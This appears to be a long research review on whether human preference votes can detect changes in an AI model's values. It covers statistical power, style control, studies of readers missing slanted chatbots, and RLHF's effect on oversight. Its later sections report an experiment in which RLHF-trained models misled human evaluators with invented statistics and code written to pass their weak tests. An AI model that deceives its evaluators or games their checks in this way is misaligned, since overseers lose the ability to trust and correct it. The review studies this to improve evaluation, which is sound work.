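Suppose, for illustration, that style raises a model's score by 0.25 on every prompt, and the value change lowers it by 1.0 on the 2% of prompts where it makes a difference. The 0.25 is close to the 0.249 that Arena published for length in 2024. However, *RSI Arena* (2026) got 0.169 and 0.394 when it applied the same method to two stages of its own voting. The 1.0 and the 2% are assumptions.

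| Prompts | Share | Log-odds | New version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.25 | 56.2% |
| Value-laden | 2% | 0.25 - 1.0 = -0.75 | 32.1% |
| All | 100% | | 55.7% |

The last figure is 0.98 × 56.2% + 0.02 × 32.1%. Without the value change, the new version would win 56.2% of comparisons on every kind of prompt. Raters reject the new version about two to one on the 2% of prompts where its values matter, but its overall win rate falls by only 0.48 percentage points, or about 3 Elo points.

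People who run A/B tests call this dilution. Deng and Hu (2015) explain in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* that the usual formula multiplies the effect on the affected cases by their share of the total. Here that gives 24.1 points × 0.02 = 0.48 points. They show that this formula can fail for measures averaged within each user first, but it holds when every vote counts once. Deng and Hu worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where some features affect less than 0.1% of traffic. Microsoft required a separate analysis of the affected traffic when a feature affected less than 20% of the total.

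Detecting the 0.48 points takes two groups of votes, or arms. One compares the old version with the new one. The other compares the old version with a copy of the new one that has the new style but the old values. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, the number of votes in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p1(1-p1) + p2(1-p2))/(p1-p2)²

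Here p1 and p2 are the two win rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The squared bracket is about 7.85, the next bracket is 0.493, and the squared gap between the win rates is 0.004827², or 0.0000233. This gives about 166,000 votes per arm. The total of 332,000 is more than Arena had collected by January 2024. About 600 votes are enough to show that the new version beats the old one.

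A developer rarely has a copy of the new version with the old values. Without that copy for comparison, 55.7% looks like a win, and more votes only make the win more certain. More votes can reveal a rare value change only if the developer has something to compare the result with.

The number of votes needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, as Unofficial Google Data Science's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016) explains for A/B tests. If the value change affected 1% of prompts instead of 2%, each arm would need about 664,000 votes.

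The same rule makes a targeted test very cheap. On value-laden prompts alone, the gap between the arms is 24.1 points, and the formula gives 63 votes per arm. If the responses also have equal style, the second arm becomes unnecessary, because two versions with the same values would split the votes 50-50. The value change alone gives log-odds of -1.0, so the new version should win 26.9% of the time. The number of votes needed to distinguish that from 50% is:

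n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.269 × 0.731))²/(0.5 - 0.269)²

This comes to 34.3, so about 35 votes are enough. Most of the reduction from 332,000 votes comes from choosing the right prompts. Equalising the style helps less, reducing the total from 126 to 35.

The 35 votes should come from different prompts, since 35 votes on the debt question would show only how raters felt about that one answer. According to Microsoft's guidance on A/B tests, the affected part of the traffic must be large enough by itself. If 2% of prompts are value-laden, finding 35 takes about 1,750 ordinary prompts. Sorting that many is manageable, but the person doing it must already suspect which value has changed.

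### Raters give the change no weight

If b_v is zero, the value term disappears even when v is 1. In the example, the new version would win 56.2% of value-laden comparisons, the same as elsewhere, and 50% of those with equal style. Neither carefully chosen prompts nor any number of votes could then reveal the change, because raters would vote the same way if the values had not changed.

A rare change that raters dislike still alters some votes. Those votes are hard to find among all the others, but better prompts or a large enough sample with a second arm can solve that. When raters give a change no weight, their votes contain no information about it, so a developer would have to look at what the responses recommend instead of which ones won.

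A small weight can be mistaken for zero. If the value change lowered the new version's score by only 0.1, that version would win 47.5% of comparisons that involve values and have equal style, and detecting this deficit would take about 3,100 votes. A test with 35 votes has a margin of error of about 17 points. An even split in such a small test is therefore weak evidence that raters don't mind the change, and no evidence that the values are the same.

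### Raters disagree about the change

Suppose half the raters like the advice to keep the debt secret, with a weight of +1.0, and half dislike it, with a weight of -1.0. When style is equal, the new version wins 73.1% of the votes in the first group and 26.9% in the second. The average is 50%, the same as if no rater cared about the advice. If style adds 0.25, the win rates rise to 77.7% and 32.1%. Their average is 54.9%, slightly below the 56.2% that style alone would give.

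More votes from the same mix of people won't reveal the split. The developer needs to know who cast each vote, or at least to have several votes from each person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this kind of missing information hidden context. It proves that when raters differ in ways the data doesn't record, fitting a Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by their average chance of beating the alternatives, as the voting rule called the Borda count does.

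This rule can ignore how much an option matters to each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If they make up 80% of voters, information about the grant could lose the vote 80% to 20%, even if the majority find it only a little tedious and the rest can't afford college without the grant. The chatbot then learns to mention the grant less.

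Even a full set of pairwise results can hide a deep division among users. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two imaginary electorates ranking six models. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from A to F and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. In the second, users have ten different rankings, but all put F fourth. Both electorates produce the same percentages for every pair of models, so Bradley-Terry ranks F last for both. Yet F is the favourite of 40% of users in the first electorate and of nobody in the second. A model whose values appeal strongly to a large minority can therefore get the same score as one that everybody finds mediocre.

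Real raters also disagree in ways that a ranking doesn't show. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the expert and non-expert choices in MultiPref. In 2,885 comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two non-experts. The experts and non-experts picked opposite winners in 9.2% of these, but the ranking of the six models was the same for both groups.

Jha argues that the identical rankings were partly luck. Two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart, and he estimates they had a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance that at least one would move is 86%, assuming that changing raters affects each model independently. Jha didn't examine what the groups disagreed about, so the 9.2% doesn't measure disagreement over values.

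In Jha's results, switching from experts to non-experts typically moved a model's win rate by about 1.9 points, four times the 0.48 points by which the value change lowers it in the worked example. If the two arms of the test had even slightly different mixes of raters, that difference could outweigh the effect of the value change, however many votes there were.

### Style and values change together

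Suppose the new version writes one unit more than the old one whenever it condones secrecy, and otherwise writes the same amount. Then s and v are always equal, and the formula becomes (b_s + b_v)·s. Votes of this kind, however many there are, can show only the sum of the weights. If the sum is -0.75, raters may like length (0.25) and dislike secrecy (-1.0), or they may dislike length (-0.75) and have no view on secrecy (0).

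*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) calls the missing condition overlap. To measure the effect of one feature, an analyst needs texts with and without it that are otherwise alike. Randomly assigning responses to raters doesn't provide this. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) notes that researchers can usually randomise only whole texts, not individual features. An estimate for one feature is then reliable only if that feature is uncorrelated with any unmeasured features that also affect readers.

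More often, style and values are only partly linked, and the analyst measures style but not values. This leads to omitted-variable bias, in which a regression credits the effect of something missing to whatever it goes with. Suppose that, on average, v = d·s, so that each extra unit of length makes the value change more likely by d. Substituting this into the formula gives:

b_s·s + b_v·d·s = (b_s + b_v·d)·s

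An analyst who leaves out v will therefore estimate the weight of style as roughly b_s + b_v·d. If b_s = 0.25 and b_v = -1.0, as before, and d = 0.1, the estimated weight is 0.25 - 0.1 = 0.15. If the new responses average one unit longer, the raw gap between the versions is also about 0.15. An analyst who controls for style will then attribute the whole gap to length and conclude that the versions are equal.

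The corrected result would have been the same if the values hadn't changed, because the gap and the weight would both have been 0.25. The only trace of the value change is a lower weight on length, which looks as if raters had come to like long answers less. If raters had liked the change, the weight would have risen to 0.35, and the correction would have removed their approval too.

Logistic regression, which style control uses, adds a smaller distortion. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (Matthews and Badi, 2014), a paper on clinical trials, gives an approximation that here amounts to:

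estimated weight ≈ (b_s + b_v·d)/√(1 + 0.35·b_v²·u)

where u is the variance in v that style doesn't explain. If u is 0.09, the estimate shrinks from 0.150 to 0.148. The shrinkage occurs even when style and values are unrelated. Matthews and Badi derived the formula for bell-shaped variables, so it's only a rough guide for a yes-or-no difference like v.

The calculation assumes that the developer estimates the weight from votes on these two versions alone. Arena estimates it from votes on many models, so one model's value change would barely affect the estimate. Arena would subtract about 0.25 from the gap of 0.15, leaving the new version about 0.10 below the old one. The value effect would disappear from Arena's scores only if length and the value were correlated across much of the leaderboard.

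Style control can change rankings a lot, so it matters what it removes. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether adjusting for formatting brought their own rankings closer to the results of seven tests of ability, and found no clear improvement. They conclude that the data can't show how much of what style control removes is bias and how much is quality. The tests don't measure values, so it is unknown whether style control also removes differences in values.

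Two studies of AI models suggest that style and values often change together. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave five small open models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. They inferred how each model ranked 301 values, first from the option it chose in a short answer and then from longer answers containing 5, 10 or 20 arguments. They asked the models to list the arguments in order of importance and used GPT-4o to identify the values in them.

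The rankings from short and long answers correlated only weakly. This comparison is imperfect because a choice and an order of arguments are different measures. The long answers are easier to compare with one another, and their rankings also varied with the number of arguments. The rankings from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than they matched those from 5. Some of the variation was random, since the models weren't fully consistent even when they answered the same question at the same length. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the effect may be weaker in the leading models, which are far larger. But if it holds, a developer who trains a model to write more could unintentionally change the values it expresses.

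In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to adopt one of 12 styles and compared the results with the same models' ordinary responses. Another language model judged which response showed more of each trait. Concise responses seemed more expert than ordinary ones only 25.6% of the time. When Qwen3-8B was told to be engaging in everyday conversation, its responses seemed more impartial than its ordinary ones about 30% of the time. The impartiality result is more relevant here because impartiality is closer to a value than expertise is. Human raters might have judged the responses differently, and the automated judge may have mistaken shortness for a lack of expertise.

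Trying to fix this by adding more features to style control can make it worse. Li and colleagues suggest that Arena's method could include a count of words associated with refusal, but this would treat part of a decision to refuse as style. Lin and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which a fuller description of a text leaves out less that matters but makes the feature of interest easier to predict from the rest, which reduces overlap.

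Producing responses in which one trait changes without the other works better, but it isn't always possible. When Cho and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to be both engaging and impartial, its responses seemed more impartial than usual 48% of the time, up from 30%, and were still more engaging 99% of the time. When they asked Llama-3-8B to be both concise and expert, it seemed more expert than usual 71% of the time, up from 28%, but was more concise only 48% of the time, down from 81%.

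## Whether readers notice a value difference

When a value change doesn't affect raters' votes, the raters may have noticed it and not minded, or they may have missed it. Researchers can't tell which from the votes alone, so they have to ask people what they perceive in a model's output.

The most direct test would change a model's values, hold its style fixed, and have raters compare the two versions without knowing which was which. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. Several studies have tested something similar in different ways. Most suggest that people miss a lot, but the largest suggests the opposite.

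### Partial versions of the missing experiment

*EVALUESTEER* (2025) tests reward models on responses that vary independently in values and style, with everything else held constant. These responses would also suit a test of human raters, but the study used none. Without information about the user, the reward models consistently prioritize style over values. The people whose ratings trained them may do the same, but training can also exaggerate a mild human preference, as it did with lists.

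In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) showed human readers one response at a time. They had a language model write dilemmas in which two values conflict. In one, the eldest cousin wonders whether to propose sharing the care of a sick grandmother, which might embarrass the aunt who insists she can manage. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, then gave advice, either as usual or with instructions to favour two values from a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and achievement. Each of 51 people read five ordinary responses and five steered ones, and rated how strongly each emphasised six values, from 1 (no emphasis) to 6 (very strong emphasis).

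Readers noticed the change, but only slightly. They rated the two favoured values an average of 4.44 in the ordinary responses and 4.62 in the steered ones, a difference of about a fifth of a step on the scale, while their ratings for other values hardly changed. An automated measure showed a much clearer effect. In the main evaluation, the correlation between the values in a response and the priorities of the person it was meant for rose from 0.13 to 0.37. Human readers distinguished less sharply between values, giving an average of 3.2, or "a little emphasis", even to those that the researchers' classifier labelled irrelevant to the dilemma.

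Poole and Jahanbakhsh steered the model with instructions instead of retraining it, to limit differences in style, but they didn't equalise style. The task named each value, which gave participants an advantage over ordinary raters. But participants never saw the two kinds of response to a dilemma side by side, which put them at a disadvantage.

In a companion study, 52 people scored how well a response's reasoning supported its advice. Ordinary responses averaged 4.10 out of 5 and steered ones 4.04. The raters were told to ignore whether they agreed with the advice, so the similar scores don't mean they did their task badly. But a developer who tracked only this score would have little reason to suspect that the model's priorities had changed.

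### Writing and talking with a slanted model

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others used GPT-3 as a writing assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Whenever a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word.

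Afterwards, participants said whether they agreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of people who shared the assistant's view disagreed. Among those it argued against, 30% disagreed, but more than half agreed. The assistant still changed people's opinions, with 45% of those who used the version that favoured social media saying that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

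People who looked for the slant found it easily. The researchers asked separate raters what opinion each suggestion in a sample expressed. The raters classed 86% of full-sentence suggestions as supporting the intended side and 8% as balanced. For suggestions that only finished a sentence the writer had begun, 62% were classed as supporting the intended side.

These raters had an easier job than the writers, though. They only had to decide what one sentence argued, while the writers had to judge a series of suggestions from memory, after using them for something else. The writers' question also combined reasonableness and balance, and a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced. Some writers may have noticed the slant and agreed anyway because the suggestions made sense.

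The gap between 10% and 30% matters for the debt example. A user who already hopes to keep the secret is like the writers who agreed with the assistant, and is probably the least likely to notice that the new version leans towards concealment.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked people directly whether a chatbot was biased. They had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talk to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants asked it about obscure policies, such as covenant marriages, and also played a mayor dividing a budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. The biased models often moved people against their own party's leanings. For example, Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage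 points and raised veterans' services by 5.5.

At the end of the study, 54% of participants who had used a biased model called it likely or definitely biased. That is barely better than chance, and some of them may suspect every chatbot of bias. Comparing their answers with those of people who used the neutral model would help test this, but Fisher and colleagues left the neutral group's answers out of their analysis.

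Recognising the bias didn't seem to protect people from it. The researchers found no significant difference in how much the models influenced people who recognised the bias and people who didn't, though they warn that the study may have been too small to detect one. People also formed their opinion of the model during the same conversation that influenced them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of recognition.

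An explicit warning about bias seems to make people harder to persuade, but raters comparing two versions of a model don't get one. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans, in which ChatGPT discussed a misconception each participant held about economic policy. Participants who first read a short message that ChatGPT was biased against their party were persuaded less than a control group, so the warning may have made them less likely to accept a correction.

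The bias in Fisher and colleagues' experiment may have been hard to spot because it lay in how the models framed the issues. When the researchers used GPT-4 to label the budget conversations, they found no significant difference in persuasion techniques between the biased and neutral models. But security came up more in the conservative model's responses, and fairness came up more in the liberal model's. Both are legitimate considerations, so to detect the bias, someone reading a single response would have to notice what it leaves out.

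People's general impressions of a model are no better a guide to its influence. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 150 people used a model from one of three companies, and their priorities shifted temporarily towards values that concern the self. All three models got favourable ratings, and these ratings didn't explain the shift. The study was too small to rule out modest differences between the companies.

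### Defending the response one rejected

People may not know well why they chose one response over another, even when they have just compared the two. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this using choice blindness, an effect that psychologists first demonstrated by asking people to choose between two faces and secretly swapping the one they chose for the other. Wu's 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF. After half of their choices, a new page showed the response they had chosen and asked them to write why. On four of these pages, each participant instead saw the response they had rejected and was told that they had chosen it.

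Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% figure makes participants seem less aware of the swaps than they were. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant objected, in their written reason, that this wasn't the response they had chosen. Criticising its quality didn't count. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of the written reasons also fitted the original choice better than the response on the screen.

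Raters may still be able to see differences between responses side by side, because the swap happened only when participants could see one response and had to rely on memory for the other. Their votes were genuine, but many of their preferences were probably weak to begin with, since they agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time.

Wu also didn't select pairs that differed in values. In earlier research that Wu cites, people noticed a third to a half of the secret changes to their own answers on moral questions. People may hold a moral position more firmly than a preference between two chatbot responses.

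Wu's experiment shows that the reasons people give for a vote are poor evidence of what led to it. A developer therefore can't rely on raters' comments to learn whether the advice to hide the debt affected their votes. Raters who mention only the clear headings may still have noticed the advice, and those who praise its tact may have voted for other reasons.

### Missing moral content while looking for it

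People also miss moral content when their only task is to find it. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) reanalysed more than 250,000 annotations that nearly 700 people had made of tweets, Reddit comments and news articles. The annotators had marked which of five moral themes (care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity) each text expressed. They often disagreed, so the researchers used a statistical model that estimates the right labels and each annotator's reliability together, giving more weight to more reliable annotators.

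By these estimates, annotators missed 52.7% of the moral content on average and saw a theme in 10.1% of the cases where it was absent. AI models missed 19.4% but had more false alarms, at 16.1%. Trained annotators did only a little better than crowd workers. Trained annotators who read tweets and Reddit comments missed between 41% and 59%, depending on the theme, while crowd workers who read news missed between 55% and 61%.

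Adding readers doesn't automatically help. If three annotators each independently miss 52.7% of themes, a majority vote misses 54%. Counting a theme as present whenever any of the three marks it would cut misses to about 15%, but would raise false alarms from 10% to 27%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because all three are likely to miss the same subtle content.

The 52.7% is open to doubt because the "right" labels are themselves estimated from the annotators' work, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as moral content. In one text that no annotator marked, the writer asks whether France's president should dispose of "the Algerian dictator". Claude Sonnet 4 found care, fairness and authority in it, which some readers would call perceptive and others a stretch. An independent expert agreed with the AI in most of the disputed cases the researchers selected. None of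 these texts was chatbot advice, and spotting a moral theme in a tweet is a different task from spotting which of two responses gives that theme less weight.

### Readers who saw the slant

The strongest evidence that people can notice a value difference comes from a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked 10,007 Americans to judge the partisan slant of the responses. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the readers compared responses head to head without knowing which models had written them. They made 180,126 assessments, about 18 per reader.

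Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw a weaker slant, in the models of seven. Readers perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated close to neutral on average.

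In this study, even Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in responses that many of them presumably agreed with. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who shared the assistant's view rarely noticed its slant.

Readers also noticed when the researchers instructed models to be neutral. They saw less slant in the new responses, trusted them more and thought they were better. On the death penalty, for example, one of Alibaba's models had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, while a Google model with the neutral instruction presented strong arguments from both sides.

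But the instruction also changed the style of the responses. Neutral responses were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and readers may have reacted to these words more than to how the responses treated the arguments. A model could learn to call every issue complex and then argue for one side as before. Perceived slant can also differ from actual slant. Hall acknowledges that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct, and on a question like the death penalty there is no agreed neutral response to compare against.

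### Does asking make the difference?

People may notice what they are asked about and miss the rest, which would reconcile these results. The table shows, for each study, when readers learned what to look for and whether they saw two responses side by side.

| Study | When readers learned what to look for | Second response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | After writing | No | 10% to 30% disagreed that the assistant was balanced and reasonable |
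| Fisher and colleagues | After the conversation | No | 54% called a biased model biased |
| Skorski and Landowska | Before reading | No | Annotators missed 52.7% of moral content |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | During the rating task | No | Ratings of the favoured values rose by 0.19 |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | During the rating task | Yes | Readers saw a consistent slant |

The explanation is too simple. Jakesch and colleagues' writers and Fisher and colleagues' participants were also asked directly, and many still reported no slant. Being asked late may have made it harder for them to notice, but the moral annotators knew from the start what to look for and still missed half of it.

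Asking raters to look for value differences may still help. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, raters' overall scores better reflected a text's errors when they also had to look for errors, but nobody seems to have tried the same with values. People also sometimes notice a difference without being asked. In 2025, some expert testers felt uneasy about an update to GPT-4o even though nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.

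The subject was also familiar to Westwood and colleagues' readers. Many Americans have years of practice at telling a Democratic argument from a Republican one on issues such as school vouchers or birthright citizenship. Fisher and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately chose little-known policies for their opinion task. Few people have similar practice at sorting relationship advice by how much candour it calls for.

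The differences between responses may also have been larger. Responses from eight companies' models can openly contradict each other on a policy, whereas those from two versions of one model may differ only in a clause about not worrying the partner. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Jakesch and colleagues designed their assistant to be strongly one-sided and most of its users still called it balanced.

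The side-by-side display is harder to rule out as an explanation. Someone who reads only the case against the death penalty may not think of victims' families until another response mentions them. Of the studies in the table, only Westwood and colleagues' study gave readers a second response to compare, so the studies can't separate the effect of the display from the effect of the question.

The studies also measure different things. Jakesch et al. and Fisher et al. report how many individuals noticed a slant. Westwood et al. report averages over many judgements, which can reveal a slant that most individuals miss. With about 7,500 assessments per model, a 52% to 48% split would be enough to rule out chance if each assessment were a simple choice between left and right. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, readers' average rating also shifted detectably, but too little to suggest that a typical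 reader noticed anything. Averaging many readers' ratings may therefore reveal a value change that any one of them would probably miss, provided they are asked about it.

An experiment could settle much of this by showing the same pairs of responses to two groups. One group would say which response is better, and the other would say which more readily supports withholding information from a partner. Half of each group would see the responses one at a time, to isolate the effect of showing them side by side.

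No existing study quite matches the debt example. In a pairwise comparison, raters would see both pieces of advice, as Westwood and colleagues' readers did, but nobody would ask them about candour, and the new version suggests silence only in passing. Raters using a thumbs-up button wouldn't see the old advice.

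## When ratings both train and approve a model

Developers often rely on similar raters twice, first to train a new version of a model and then to help decide whether to release it. If both groups like the same things and miss the same differences in values, the second group can't correct the first group's mistakes.

### How the loop works

Raters pick the longer or tidier response a little more often, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to score such responses higher. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the next version writes longer responses with more headings. The developer then asks new raters to compare the two versions. They like length and headings too, so the new version wins, and the developer takes the win as evidence that training worked. The developer may also use their votes to train the version after that.

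A preference for a style can also grow during training, as when a few biased comparison pairs made a reward model strongly favor lists.

A second check is useful when it finds problems that the first one missed. Suppose 20 of every 100 pieces of advice from the old version are bad, and raters notice 12 of them. Training discourages those 12, and the new version replaces six with good advice and six with bad advice that raters don't notice. It gives 14 bad pieces of advice, and similar raters notice none of them. Approval rises from 88% to 100%, but the share of good advice rises only from 80% to 86%. A reviewer who could spot 60% of bad advice, however the model phrased it, would have found about eight of the 14.

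Using ratings for both training and approval can also hide a value change that the ratings didn't cause. A developer might change a model's values in another way, such as with new example conversations, and also train the same version on ratings. The training on ratings gives that version a style that raters like better, which can offset any dislike of the value change when they review it.

### Answers that grow with each round

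Length is the easiest part of the loop to measure. Researchers usually study the loop with automated judges, because training a model over several rounds takes more comparisons than people can supply. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 70B judge its own responses. In each round, the model wrote four responses to a prompt and scored them out of five, and the researchers trained it to prefer its best response to its worst. Over three versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% to 20.4%. The responses also became longer, so some of that gain may have come from their length.

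*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a more extreme case, in which a separate reward model ranked a small model's responses. By the third round, the average response was nearly three times as long as GPT-4's, and some responses contained meaningless repetition. The raw win rate had climbed quickly, but the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result for responses of equal length, was only 12%. Penalizing length during training largely prevented the growth in length.

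The choice of measure can decide which model looks better. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that went through three rounds of the same training with differently designed reward models. The model that wrote 65% longer responses had the higher raw win rate (41.5% to 38.6%) but the lower length-controlled win rate (39.0% to 40.4%). The paper's own method, which scores several aspects of quality separately, produced the shortest responses in the comparison and the highest length-controlled win rate, 56.5%, so the growth in length isn't inevitable.

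Human reviewers can still notice when training has pushed a style further than people like. For example, they would probably object to meaningless repetition, even though many of them like longer answers. Flaws that both the reward model and the reviewers overlook are harder to catch.

### An experiment with human reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on whether training can make a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a reward learned from ratings. The researchers had people judge a model's work before and after RLHF, on tasks with known answers.

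In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues trained both groups, dropped careless applicants and paid more for correct judgements. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced the work.

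For the question-answering task, the researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They lacked enough human ratings for programming, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. This roughly matched the behaviour of the evaluators, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study.

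| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong work approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. After a model was trained on judgements of arguments, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They worked at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the questions both times and spending slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds, up from 540).

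Before training, the question-answering model often revealed its mistakes by contradicting itself or citing irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and it invented more believable evidence, such as economic statistics. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

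Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct work. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' approval of wrong work increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused most of the problem. The researchers warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs may be fooled as the evaluators were.

### The dispute over the experiment

The experiment used Llama 2 7B and Deepseek-Coder 7B, which are small and now old. Nobody appears to have repeated the human part of the study, and a later analysis of the code raises serious doubts about the question-answering results.

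In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found that the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct.

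Chandna and colleagues ran the original code with the reward based on Arena votes and saw the original pattern, with the reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the older model or its instructions as well as on the missing text.

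This critique has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues had a small computing budget, so they reran only one of the three cases, and they didn't test whether people would still approve wrong answers from the corrected model. Their case against the programming result is weaker because they didn't retrain that model, though they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. In reply to their questions, Wen and colleagues defended the limits as part of the design, arguing that real raters can't check long documents either.

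A developer who wanted accurate answers about a passage would certainly let the model read it, so we can't infer much about normal practice on such questions from the size of the original effect. But some questions can't be settled by reading a passage. In the debt example, no reward model can look up whether the user should tell their partner, and training could easily favour whichever advice sounds more considerate. A reviewer could at least see what the response recommends, whereas Wen and colleagues' evaluators couldn't tell from a response that a statistic was invented.

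### Causing a value change and failing to reveal it

Training a model on ratings can change its values. Ratings can also fail to reveal a change that has another cause. These are separate claims, and there is good evidence against a broad version of the first.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) through two stages of training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses. In the second, it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. At intervals, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o classified each response as supporting, opposing or neutral.

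Fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its probability of a neutral response on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, instead raised its support for immigration by 15 points. Both datasets are meant to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it a view on immigration.

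Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on HH-RLHF and on another common preference dataset, UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from AI. They conclude that this training changed the models' stances little or not at all. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected responses took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style.

Their own figures for UltraFeedback are less clear-cut. The table shows how much support rose on three topics under three training methods. PPO trains against a separate reward model, while DPO and SimPO learn directly from the preference pairs.

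| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 points | +7 points | +11 points |
| Immigration | +11 points | +2 points | +18 points |
| Action on climate change | +20 points | +1 point | +27 points |

"Barely moved" is fair for only some of these combinations. A rise of 27 points is larger than the 15 points that Bhatia and colleagues count as a real effect of fine-tuning, and neutral responses became less common in all nine cases.

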